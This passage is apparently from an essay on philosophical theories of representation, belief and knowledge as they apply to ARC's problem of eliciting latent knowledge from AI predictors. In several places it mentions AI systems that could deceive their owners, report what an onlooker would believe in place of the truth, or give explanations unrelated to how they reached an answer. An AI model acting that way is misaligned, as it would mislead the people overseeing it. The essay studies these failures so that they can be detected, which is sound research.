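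Artiga takes a rough test for use from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea. If strengthening the match between $R$ and $S$ makes success more likely, and weakening it makes success less likely, we have some evidence that the system uses the correspondence. The test requires an intervention that changes the relation while leaving other things alone, as with the cricket's firing rates. Many people have found structures in neural networks that resemble what the networks deal with, but Artiga thinks no one has yet shown that performance depends on the match between relations. Harding's criteria for representation in language models also include use, though they start from information rather than structure.

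### Two networks with identical answers

Two imaginary networks illustrate the difference. Both answer questions of the form "Which of these two cities lies further east?" for five cities, whose rough longitudes in degrees are Madrid (−4), Paris (2), Berlin (13), Warsaw (21) and Kyiv (30.5). There are ten possible pairs.

The *table network* stores ten answers, one for each pair of cities, and looks up the relevant one. The *coordinate network* stores five numbers, one for each city, and names the city with the larger number. Both networks answer all ten questions correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers.

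Now an experimenter changes one stored item in each network. In the coordinate network, the coordinate for Paris changes from 2 to 25. In the table network, the entry for Paris and Warsaw changes from "Warsaw" to "Paris". The networks then output the following answers to the four questions about Paris.

| Paris compared with | Both networks before | Coordinate network after the change | Table network after the change |
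|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Berlin | Berlin | Paris | Berlin |
| Warsaw | Warsaw | Paris | Paris |
| Kyiv | Kyiv | Kyiv | Kyiv |

One change to the coordinate network flips two answers, exactly the two that should flip if Paris were at 25 degrees east. The experimenter can also predict the effects of other changes. Moving Paris to 15 should flip only the answer about Berlin, moving it to 40 should flip Berlin, Warsaw and Kyiv, and moving it to −10 should flip only Madrid. Two answers flipping together would be weak evidence by itself, since a table might happen to store them in the same place. That coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for a whole series of flips that match the map.

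The change to the table network flips one answer and leaves the others unchanged. The answers now put Paris east of Warsaw, Warsaw east of Berlin, and Berlin east of Paris, which is impossible. A table of ten yes-or-no entries can take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ forms, but only $5! = 120$ of them describe a possible order from west to east. The coordinate network can produce only those 120, provided that no two cities share a number. Even if it misplaces Paris, its answers still describe a possible map.

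Reading the stored items without changing them would be a poor way to tell the networks apart. Each city appears in four of the table's entries. If we count how many of the four list it as the more easterly city, we get 0 for Madrid, 1 for Paris, 2 for Berlin, 3 for Warsaw and 4 for Kyiv. Multiplying these counts by 8.8 and subtracting 5.1 gives every city's longitude to within two degrees. A researcher using a simple probe could therefore conclude that the table network contains the longitudes. The information is there in some sense, but no step in the network adds up those entries, and no answer depends on the total.

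Knowing a layout therefore seems to differ from having states that correlate with right answers. The coordinate network meets Lee and Calder's conditions. Its stored numbers correspond to the cities, with $R$ as "is larger than" and $S$ as "is further east than". A component compares the numbers, and when the match gets worse, the score drops from ten out of ten to eight. The difference would also matter outside the laboratory. If Lisbon is added to the coordinate network as −9, the network can answer five new questions, whereas the table network needs five new entries. For a hundred cities, the table would need 4,950 entries.

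The conditions also limit what the coordinate network knows. Its numbers match the distances between the cities as well as their order, but the task uses only the order. Moving Paris from 2 to 12 changes no answers, and neither does multiplying every number by ten. On the structural view, the network therefore represents which cities are further east, but we should not yet say it represents how far apart they are. To represent distances, it would need a task such as "Is Paris or Warsaw nearer to Berlin in longitude?" and a component that subtracts one city's number from another's.

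But the table network may also have a structural correspondence. We can define a relation $R$ such that the input state for Paris bears $R$ to the input state for Berlin whenever the stored entry for that pair names Berlin. This relation matches "is further west than". The network's outputs depend on it, and correcting a wrong entry improves the score.

Artiga gives an example from nature that suggests this is more than a trick. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar and do badly once the paint has gone. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with nectar and continue to do well. The bees' success depends on whether a link inside them matches a lasting link in the world, so a single learned association seems to pass the test for use.

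Shea's stricter condition excludes both cases because it requires some component that responds to the relation between the vehicles. The coordinate network has one, since its comparison takes two numbers that exist independently of it and responds to which is larger. In the table network, $R$ holds between Paris and Berlin only because the network gives that answer, so $R$ can't explain why the network gives it. This seems a good reply, but its drawback is that the difference between the two networks then depends a good deal on how they process their states, and not only on what the states resemble.

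We would naturally say that the table network knows ten facts, but it has no layout. ARC's direct translator needs something like a layout to give answers that are consistent with one another in unfamiliar cases.

### Rocks, recorders and a sunken chart

Some of the best-known doubts about this view within AI alignment come from a series of posts by the researcher Alex Flint. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looked for a physics-level definition of what it means for knowledge to build up in a region of space. Flint wanted the definition for cases like a robot vacuum cleaner that has built up a sophisticated model of human psychology. Its owner would want to find out, even if the machine had never acted on the model, and asking wouldn't help if the machine might deceive people. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

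The simplest proposal was that knowledge builds up when a region comes to resemble its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a coastline on it. But a map in a computer's memory looks nothing like a coast. This counts against visual resemblance more than against structural correspondence, where $R$ may be any physical relation. Allowing any relation, though, makes it very hard to recognise a map by looking at the computer at a single moment.

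Flint then turned to *mutual information*, which measures how much one can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another. A rock in orbit has a lot of mutual information with human affairs, because light reflected from the Earth constantly disturbs its surface, but it would be odd to say that the rock knows about them. Flint next counted only information held in a digital form, as in a computer's memory. That excludes the rock, but a machine that only records everything its camera sees would then know more than a person who understands what they see but forgets most of it.

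A defender of the structural view can accept all of this. The rock and the recorder show that carrying information is too easy to count as knowledge, and structural theorists already say the same about correspondence. Nothing in the rock responds to the relations among its disturbed atoms. The recorder keeps its footage but doesn't use it for anything that would go worse if the footage were wrong.

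Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tests for use directly with an example about two go-karts. One kart uses a camera to work out the shape of the next bend and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects slightly and continues. Suppose the world were frozen as each kart entered a right-hand bend, and the bend were replaced with a left-hand one. The planning kart would take the new bend worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally, because it has committed to what it learned. The bumping kart would do just as it would have done anyway, even if it carried a hard drive full of sensor recordings. This is close to the test for use that Artiga describes, except that Flint breaks the match between map and world by changing the world instead of the map.

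Flint thinks the definition still fails, and gives a sailing ship as a counterexample. The crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart, so nobody's success ever depended on it. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate chart, and it seems strange to deny that the ship was gathering knowledge.

This objection is more serious because it challenges the condition that was supposed to solve the other problems. One reply is that "use" should cover what would happen in suitable circumstances. If the ship had survived, the chart would have guided it, and a less accurate chart would have guided it worse. In a comment under Flint's post, Charlie Steiner similarly suggested that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect someone to be around who could read it. Flint had already anticipated the appeal to what might have happened,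 and replied that the ship could be heading for a storm in which it is certain to sink.

I don't think the storm matters much if we are asking what a navigator could do with the chart, rather than what was likely to happen to this one.

The certainty of the storm affects the ship's prospects, but it doesn't change the relation between the chart and a competent reader.

The robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because nobody else is going to read its model of human psychology. If no process inside the machine ever uses the model, there is no clear reason under the structural view to call it knowledge, although the owner would be right to worry. The problem is smaller for ELK, since a structure that nothing uses does not count as latent knowledge. However, a system could use a structure on only a few inputs, and an experimenter who intervened only on ordinary inputs would miss it.

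Flint also wanted a definition that did not presuppose agents or computers. Lee and Calder's conditions don't provide one, since they start with a system that has a task. Someone studying a trained network knows where the system is but may find it harder to determine its task, especially if the model was trained only on text.

### Whether the term covers one thing

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin argues that philosophers have used "structural representation" for at least four different things and have often talked past each other as a result. A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts stand in the same relations as the parts of its target, like a map of Europe. A *structural simulation* is a computation whose steps mirror changes in the target. Facchin's example is a shop's computer that subtracts each sale from a number representing the stock. A *structural space*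 is a range of separate states whose order matches the order of the things they indicate, such as the possible heights of liquid in a thermometer. In *structural dynamics*, the way the states change over time matches the way the target changes.

Facchin also separates the question of why a state represents anything at all from that of why it represents one thing rather than another. Gładziejewski's account of structural maps addresses the first question, and some of its followers have looked elsewhere for an answer to the second. The distinction matters for ELK because it may be fairly clear that the predictor represents something but quite unclear whether it represents the diamond or an onlooker's opinion.

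Maley replies that the four are less different than they look. An array of thermometers spread over a country makes a heat map, and a series of photographs makes a video. Counting one thermometer as many vehicles but the heat map as a single one would be strange. Maley also thinks Facchin's notion of a simulation is too weak, because almost any computer program would qualify.

Even if Maley is right that these are all one family, Facchin's distinction between maps and spaces is useful for networks. The parts of a map are all present at once, so something can compare them, whereas a thermometer's column has only one height at a time. A network may likewise produce one pattern of activity for "Paris" and another for "Berlin" in separate runs, and a researcher who plots the two together may find that they lie in the right direction from each other. But each run contains only one of the patterns,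 so the network can't be sensitive to the relation between them unless it brings both together at some point or keeps a record of one.

A related objection is that structural representations don't differ from simple detectors. Morgan argues that the distinction disappears once both notions are spelled out properly, and that structural representations occur even in plants. The cricket's ear illustrates how this could be so, since an on-off cell counts as a structural representation on a loose enough definition. Artiga thinks Morgan is probably right about the loose definition, but that stricter ones exclude the cricket. A stricter definition can require that the system use the relations between vehicles, then also that some component respond to those relations, and then also that the system perform several different operations on the vehicles, such as adding and subtracting them.

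Artiga then turns this into a dilemma. If the definition is loose, structural representation is too common to be special, but if it is strict, the extra conditions may matter much more than the resemblance. Mamak and Miłkowski's account is stricter still. It requires a representational mechanism to be able to evaluate its own information, for example by checking several sources against each other. The coordinate network would fail this requirement because it never checks its five numbers against anything.

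The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants structure to explain what representation is in general. It is less of a problem for ELK, where the extra conditions are useful either way. If a network compares states whose relations match the world, and does worse when the match gets worse, then it has a picture of the world for a direct translator to translate. That remains true even if the comparing makes the states a representation and the matching only makes them accurate.

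### Thermometers and maps

In 2026 Corey Maley and Fintan Mallory disagreed about how much of this belongs in the definition. Maley argues that structural representation is *analogue* representation under another name. An analogue representation uses one magnitude to stand for another, so that more of one goes with more of the other. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* contrasts a liquid thermometer with a digital one. A column of liquid 74 cm high is taller than one 73 cm high, but the digits "74" are just a different pattern from the digits "73". A greyscale photograph extends the idea to two dimensions. Its points are arranged like those in the scene, and the shade at each point varies with the brightness there.

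This gives Maley an answer to the scrambled thermometer. "Precedes" doesn't count because somebody made it up, whereas "taller than" is a relation that heights already have. It also partly answers the worry about detectors. Suppose a sensor stops a shop's conveyor belt when the groceries reach the end. If the sensor measures the distance to the nearest item, it is a very coarse analogue device, and one could make it finer by having a light grow brighter as the milk approaches. If it detects that something has broken a beam of light, there is no underlying magnitude to recover.

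Mallory distinguished analogue from structural representation in earlier work, and *Formats of representation in large language models* keeps the distinction while conceding one technical point to Maley. Mallory's definition had required each vehicle to stand for a different thing, but there is no good reason to forbid a system from having two vehicles for the same thing. A set of states has an analogue format when its order matches the order of what it represents. This can be useful by itself, because a small error in the state then produces only a small error in the content. Structural representation also requires operations that act on the relations between the states, and adding dimensions to a medium does not add operations that use them.

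Mallory illustrates this with two language model designs. In a transformer, the design most current models use, components called attention heads compare the activations for different words by multiplying them together, which makes the relations between the activations available to later steps. An older design, the recurrent network, compresses what it has read into a single running state, and Mallory finds no operation in it that computes the relations between the words' activations.

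Suppose the coordinate network lost the component that compares its five numbers but kept the numbers in storage. For Maley, the numbers would still represent the cities' positions structurally, if they represent them at all, because their order matches the order of the cities. For Mallory, they would have only an analogue format until something compared them. Maley and Mallory would also disagree about the distances between the cities, which the numbers match but the original task never used.

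This disagreement is partly about words. Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, and accepts that answering it for brains and neural networks requires studying what later processing does with a state. Mallory's definition is more useful for finding latent knowledge because it requires that the model use the structure, which rules out arrangements that only a researcher would notice.

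Maley's insistence on magnitudes is also hard to apply to some of ARC's examples. Longitude and distance are magnitudes, but the arrows in a Bayes net stand for dependence, which doesn't obviously come in an order from less to more. Williams lists causal and social relations among those that structural representations can capture. Maley could reply that representations of such relations are of another type, perhaps symbolic. A predictor could then know that the thief's bag contains the diamond, and work out from this where the diamond will go, without having a structural representation in Maley's sense.

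## The view that the role of an internal state matters, not its resemblance to the world

A predictor could keep track of a theft with a single number that is high when the diamond is in the thief's bag and low otherwise. The number doesn't resemble a bag or a diamond, and no relation between numbers has to match the relation of being inside something. Many philosophers would still count it as a representation if it had the right role in the network.

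In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) finds two principles behind most theories of this kind. Under an *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as training. Under a *use* principle, it represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state represents, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

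### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned this combination into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks, not a complete theory of representation.

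In one of Harding's examples, BERT, an older language model from Google, has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, the researcher needs to know what would count as BERT representing a word as a noun or a verb, and what would count as BERT misrepresenting one.

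The information criterion is the easiest to test. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information that they share is

$$I(Z;h) = \mathrm{Ent}(Z) - \mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid h),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ (entropy) measures uncertainty. A probe's average loss sets an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations, so a probe with a low enough loss shows that the information is there. The information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. A single list of numbers tells us nothing until we know which other lists the network might have produced, just as one signal flag means nothing to someone who has never seen the code.

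Models often carry information they don't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer would keep updating the probability of each possible current state. A probe could read these probabilities accurately from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, but interventions failed completely, even when they replaced all the activations at the chosen point in the network. By Harding's standard, those activations carried information about the hidden state but did not represent it, at least for that task.

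The requirement that a state could be wrong is needed because some notions of information leave no room for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so. Looser notions based on correlation avoid this problem but need a standard of correctness. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how different sciences talk about representation, discusses a state that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. If we describe it as a detector of "faces or face-like things", it is never wrong. Its response to a face-like object is a mistake only if we suppose that finding faces is what matters. Harding gets the standard from the task, since misrepresenting a property will typically make the network do worse at it.

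### Testing a state by changing it

In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us," BERT should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". It might do so because some layer represents the subject as singular. To test this, an experimenter first trains several probes to read the subject's number from that layer. Nobody knows how the later layers decode this information, so Harding treats the probes as stand-ins for the ways they might. The stand-ins must be plausible, and two rough guides are to use linear probes and to use the smallest ones that succeed.

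The *ablate* intervention makes the activations less informative about number. If $h(s)$ is the list of activations for sentence $s$, $g$ is a probe and $a$ is the change, then every plausible probe has to become less certain:

$$\mathrm{Ent}\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > \mathrm{Ent}\big(g(h(s))\big).$$

For example, if a probe gave "singular" a probability of 90% before the change and 50% after it, its uncertainty would rise from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. Harding calls this the control condition. Without it, the experimenter might scramble BERT's analysis of which words belong together, see the output get worse, and wrongly conclude that BERT had been using the subject's number.

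The experimenter then runs the rest of the network. If BERT was using the information, "waves" and "wave" should become about equally likely. A worse output alone doesn't show that it was. For example, an intervention might change a model's output from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 99% "was" and 1% "were". The answer might be worse, but the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

The *modify* intervention pushes the reading towards some chosen answer $q$, such as "plural". Every plausible probe must move closer to $q$:

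$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far a probe's probabilities are from $q$. The control condition applies again. BERT should now prefer "wave".

The *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which $q$ is the truth, used when the network has made a mistake. Suppose the probes gave "noun" a probability of only 20% in the sentence about waltzes. Raising this to 80% reduces the distance to the truth from about 2.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented "waltzes". If nothing improves, the mistake needs another explanation.

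This distinction is useful for ELK because a false report can have two causes. The predictor may have misrepresented the room, in which case correcting its internal state should improve its forecasts. Or it may have represented the room accurately, but the reporter's answer didn't match that representation. An experimenter has to know the truth already to correct the state properly, so they can diagnose mistakes only in cases people understand, which are not the cases that worry ARC.

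Real experiments only approximate these interventions. Experimenters who transplant activations from another input assume that those activations were not themselves mistaken. Repeatedly erasing whatever a linear probe can find may leave information that a non-linear probe can still detect. Harding suggests searching for a change that shifts the outputs of the probes for one property, while penalising any shift in the outputs of the probes for others. No one can train a probe for every other property, so experimenters have to choose which ones to control for.

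Sometimes an experimenter can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, because the two go together throughout the training data. Harding says that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property the network represents. This would be a problem for ELK, because if "the diamond is in the vault" and "an onlooker would think so" coincide in all the training cases, there might be no fact about which one the state represents, and a better probe would not help.

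### What a single detector lacks

Suppose one unit in the SmartVault's predictor has a high value when someone has tampered with the camera. A probe can read the unit. Making the unit less informative makes the forecasts worse, and correcting it when it is wrong improves them. The unit passes all of Harding's tests even though the predictor never compares it with anything. The cricket's bat detector could pass in the same way.

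The table network from the example about cities could meet Harding's criteria. The entry it retrieves carries information about which city lies further east, the network uses the entry to answer, and a wrong entry produces a wrong answer. The coordinate network meets them for the same property. Harding's criteria therefore don't distinguish a network with a layout from one that stores ten separate facts, unless the researcher asks about another property, such as how a change to one answer should affect the others.

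A defender of structural representation would say that the detector lacks connections to other states, such as the connection between the diamond's being in the bag and its being in the van. The control condition conflicts with such connections because it requires the experimenter to change one property and keep the others fixed. Changing "the diamond is in the bag" while preserving "the diamond is in the van" could represent an impossible situation.

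Harding's framework allows a reply, because the experimenter can hold other properties fixed in the layer where they intervene and then check whether probes in *later* layers show the consequences. If the predictor infers locations from one another, the change should spread predictably. The framework's tools can therefore detect structure, although its criteria don't require it.

The owner of the vault may not need a layout, since one reliable answer to "Has someone tampered with the camera?" would be enough to reject a bad plan. Structure matters here mainly because it gives a reason to expect the answer to be reliable. If the unit's activation is high because the predictor has computed what happened to the camera, the unit has some chance of being right about a new kind of burglary.

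*Representation in large language models* raises a different objection, that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. The same activations might represent a property when BERT judges grammar but not when it fills in a missing word, so a claim about one task explains little about others. The paper also argues that misrepresentation needn't be a criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. The first objection matters more for ELK, because Harding defines a task partly by its set of inputs, and a state that meets the criteria on inputs people can check may not meet them on the rest.

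### Four standards for belief

A network can represent the content of "Penguins can fly" without treating it as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for an internal marking of claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, that the model uses to determine its output.

Some people think this search is a mistake. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet people keep track of the truth in some areas because it helps. A language model might likewise predict text better by representing what is true. For example, being able to add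 helps a model predict the last line of a correct sum.

This reply convincingly shows that the training goal doesn't rule out knowledge, but it doesn't show that any model has it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) accordingly treats whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question. Training a model to predict text also rewards it for representing what people *believe*, including their mistakes, so by the same argument models probably represent both the truth and these beliefs.

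Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a marking can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the marking is mostly right about claims about which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It excludes states that vary for reasons unrelated to truth, which could not explain why the model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test. However, people can test accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" tends to coincide with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners". A probe can learn something even more superficial. One probe scored over 80% on ordinary statements but fell to 40–60% once the researchers added negated ones.

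*Coherence* means that the marking respects logic and probability. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, which excludes markings that depend on wording. The marking should also cover combinations of claims. We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

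Partial coherence is easy to mistake for full coherence. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited GPT-J, an open language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Even full coherence would not show that a model believes a set of claims, because a consistent fiction is also coherent, and so, roughly, is the set of claims that most Westerners believe.

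*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the marking works across subjects. A direction in the activations that meant "true" for cities but "false" for numbers would fail this standard, as would a patchwork of separate markings, even if each was accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for our convenience, since a model could keep track of truth piecemeal. But it matters a great deal for ELK, where the aim is to read the marking on subjects for which nobody has labels. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

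*Use* means that the marking functions as a belief when the model produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella when someone asks what to take out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might suggest a newspaper instead. This requirement excludes markings that can be read but aren't used this way. It is a harder test than Harding's example about verbs, because a belief's effect depends on other factors, such as the model's aims. For example, more accurate beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a deceptive one mislead them.

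Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their versions of use are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein drop the requirement that error be possible, because any way of marking claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. They add coherence and uniformity, which bring back some of the organisation that a single detector lacks. These two criteria don't require a map, since a long list of correctly marked claims could be perfectly coherent.

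The four standards leave the original ELK problem largely unsolved. A state that tracked what a well-informed onlooker would believe could be accurate on every case people can check. It could be coherent and uniform, because the onlooker's beliefs might be. It could also affect the output, since the model has to predict what people say. The use standard could distinguish it from a state that tracks the truth only on a task like the earlier one, where the model forecasts what a camera outside the vault will show.

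### Testing the four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026. They trained linear probes on activations from the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its results, and from the outputs of single attention heads.

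Large models did well on accuracy. Mendozza and Søgaard tested use by steering the models. They added to the activations along the direction a probe had found, and this reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate across models. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

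Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence by using calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. The resulting score depends on the probe as well as the model. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation, the model may be inconsistent, or the probe may be misreading a consistent model. A moderate score therefore doesn't show that the model's beliefs conflict, but it does mean we can't yet reliably infer the other readings from one.

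The uniformity result is encouraging because one direction can work for many subjects. But if finding that direction takes training data from many subjects, there is less reason to trust it on a subject unlike any of them. The results for use are the most important because they go beyond what a probe can read, although steering could change an answer by changing what the model is inclined to say rather than what it treats as true.

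Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, and minimal functionalists require relatively little of that role. Someone who requires more of a belief, such as a high degree of coherence, could accept all the measurements and still not call the internal states beliefs.

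### From representing to knowing

The same drawing of a coast could be a survey, a guess, or a plan for a new harbour, so we can't tell what someone believes about the coast from the drawing alone. We also need to know what they take the drawing to be.

Chalmers makes the same point about AI by separating concepts, propositions and attitudes. If we find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system, we still can't tell "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", so we need to identify whole propositions. Even that isn't enough, because a system might represent "a war has started" as a belief, a goal or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls the search for these attitudes *propositional interpretability*. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge for researchers: recording a system's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time.

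A structural representation can amount to something like a belief without looking like a sentence, if the system relies on it as its picture of how things are. A structure used only to imagine possibilities would not qualify. A mouse with an internal map of its surroundings can *endorse* the map, in Chalmers's phrase, by treating the world as if it were laid out that way. Chalmers counts this as a generalised kind of attitude, along with a thermostat's representation of the current temperature.

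Experiments on stories illustrate the difference between content and endorsement. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave language models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what is true. Steele and colleagues found that two separable mechanisms produce this behaviour. A shared "slot" holds a value such as a colour, and a "router" selects whether the answer concerns Anna's belief or reality.

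The companion page, *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, reports a test of this. The part of the activations that holds the value when a model answers about a belief was swapped into runs where the model answers about reality, and vice versa. In three models, this moved the answer 87–95% of the way to the transplanted value. The corresponding transfer for the router was at most 16%. The slot works as if it carried no label for whose colour it is. A probe that found "blue" there would show that the model represents blue, but not whether the model treats it as a fact about the cup or about Anna's mind. The human simulator depends on a similar distinction, between what is in the vault and what an onlooker believes is there.

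Even if we found that a model takes a claim to be true, philosophers usually wouldn't call this knowledge unless the claim is true and the model isn't right by luck. The second condition is associated with Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In a well-known example, someone mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. They are right, but only because a real sheep happens to be hidden behind the dog.

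Similarly, suppose a thief in the vault puts a fake diamond on the pedestal, drops the real one behind a cabinet and runs away. A predictor that mistakes the fake for the real diamond would be right that the diamond is still in the vault, but only by accident, because it would have reached the same conclusion if the thief had escaped with the real one. An honest report of the predictor's internal state would be true in this case, but the diamond's owner would have no reason to rely on such reports in future.

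In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. They illustrated several of the definitions by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, about the claim that platypuses are mammals.

| Basis of the definition | What it takes for a model to know a claim | Verdict on the platypus claim |
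|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model believes it along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | Does not know |
| Justification | The claim is true, and the model believes it and has a rationale for it | Knows |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The model has the claim in its "knowledge bank" | None; Fierro and colleagues advise against this definition |
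| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | None; how to test for this is an open question |
| Successful prediction | The model probably knows both the claim and the relevant things that follow from it | Knows |

The model failed the strictest test because it also said that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. This seems harsh, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually allow for exceptions, and we would still say that most of them know what a platypus is. The definition based on prediction is easier to meet because the generalisation is right most of the time. Under the definition based on justification, the model passed by giving a correct step-by-step explanation. That is a weak test for ELK, because an AI might give a good explanation that had nothing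 to do with how it reached its answer.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. The definition of knowledge based on intellectual virtue had the most support among philosophers (62%) and tied for the most among computer scientists (57%). When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Respondents were more open to the idea that such models could know things in principle. These answers date from 2024, and part of the disagreement comes from people using different definitions of knowledge.

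Another approach places the justification outside the model. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, argues that the traditional definition of knowledge doesn't apply straightforwardly to neural networks, because philosophers have tied belief and justification to a point of view from which a subject can weigh reasons. A network's outputs can still deserve trust when there are good external signs that the network is reliable. Thalmann thinks the knowledge then belongs mainly to the practice of the people and institutions that train, check and correct the system. For ELK, this only moves the difficulty to the checking, which people can't do in the hard cases.

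ELK needs less than a full theory of knowledge. The owner of the vault doesn't care whether the predictor deserves credit for intellectual virtue. But the condition about luck does matter, because it concerns whether the predictor's internal state would have been different if the diamond had been gone. ARC's criteria require a robust correlation for much the same reason.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

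People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. One philosophical tradition explains this by holding that to have a belief is to behave in a way that the belief makes sense of. On this view, a person who takes an umbrella, warns friends about the weather and brings in the washing believes that it will rain, however their neurons are arranged.

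Donald Davidson described a version of this project in 1973 and called it "radical interpretation". Using only a stranger's behaviour, an interpreter works out the beliefs, desires and meanings that make the best sense of it. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter may use all the physical facts about the stranger, including facts about the brain. Chalmers sees AI interpretability as a third version, which starts from the facts about a computation. None of the three requires each belief to have its own separate state inside the system.

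Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* applies the behavioural approach to language models. Attributing beliefs is useful when a system's behaviour is coherent enough that knowing its beliefs, goals and information lets us predict what it will do next. The predictions have to work by treating the system as at least somewhat rational, so being predictable in the way a clock is isn't enough. Wilder takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Decision theory offers a precise version of the approach. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts *as if* it were assigning probabilities to events and maximising its expected benefit, and we can call those probabilities its beliefs.

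Wilder describes a test, from work with Khurram Yamin, that makes this concrete. If $b$ is an agent's belief about some unknown state $\theta$, and $A$ is its action, then $b$ should summarise all the agent's information about $\theta$:

$$A \perp \theta \mid b.$$

Once we know a system's belief, learning the truth shouldn't help us predict its action any better. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting conditions like this one in simple decision problems.

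The same condition suggests a way to look for latent knowledge. Suppose a model reports a 70% chance of flu for each of 100 patients, and 70 of them have it. If the model recommends flu medicine for 60 of those 70 patients but only 5 of the other 30, its recommendations reflect information that its reported probabilities leave out. We could conclude that the model has latent knowledge without finding the relevant activations.

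On this view, eliciting latent knowledge would mean finding the beliefs that best explain everything a model does, including what it says, and then getting its reports to agree with them. ARC's rule of thumb for spotting a dishonest reporter, described earlier, works a bit like this, because it compares a model's answer about an event with the model's predictions of the event's consequences. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, give a reason not to rely on reports alone. They had language models choose between options that varied on several graded attributes, and asked them which attribute mattered most. A statistical model of the choices predicted new ones well, but the language models had only limited ability to report what drove their choices.

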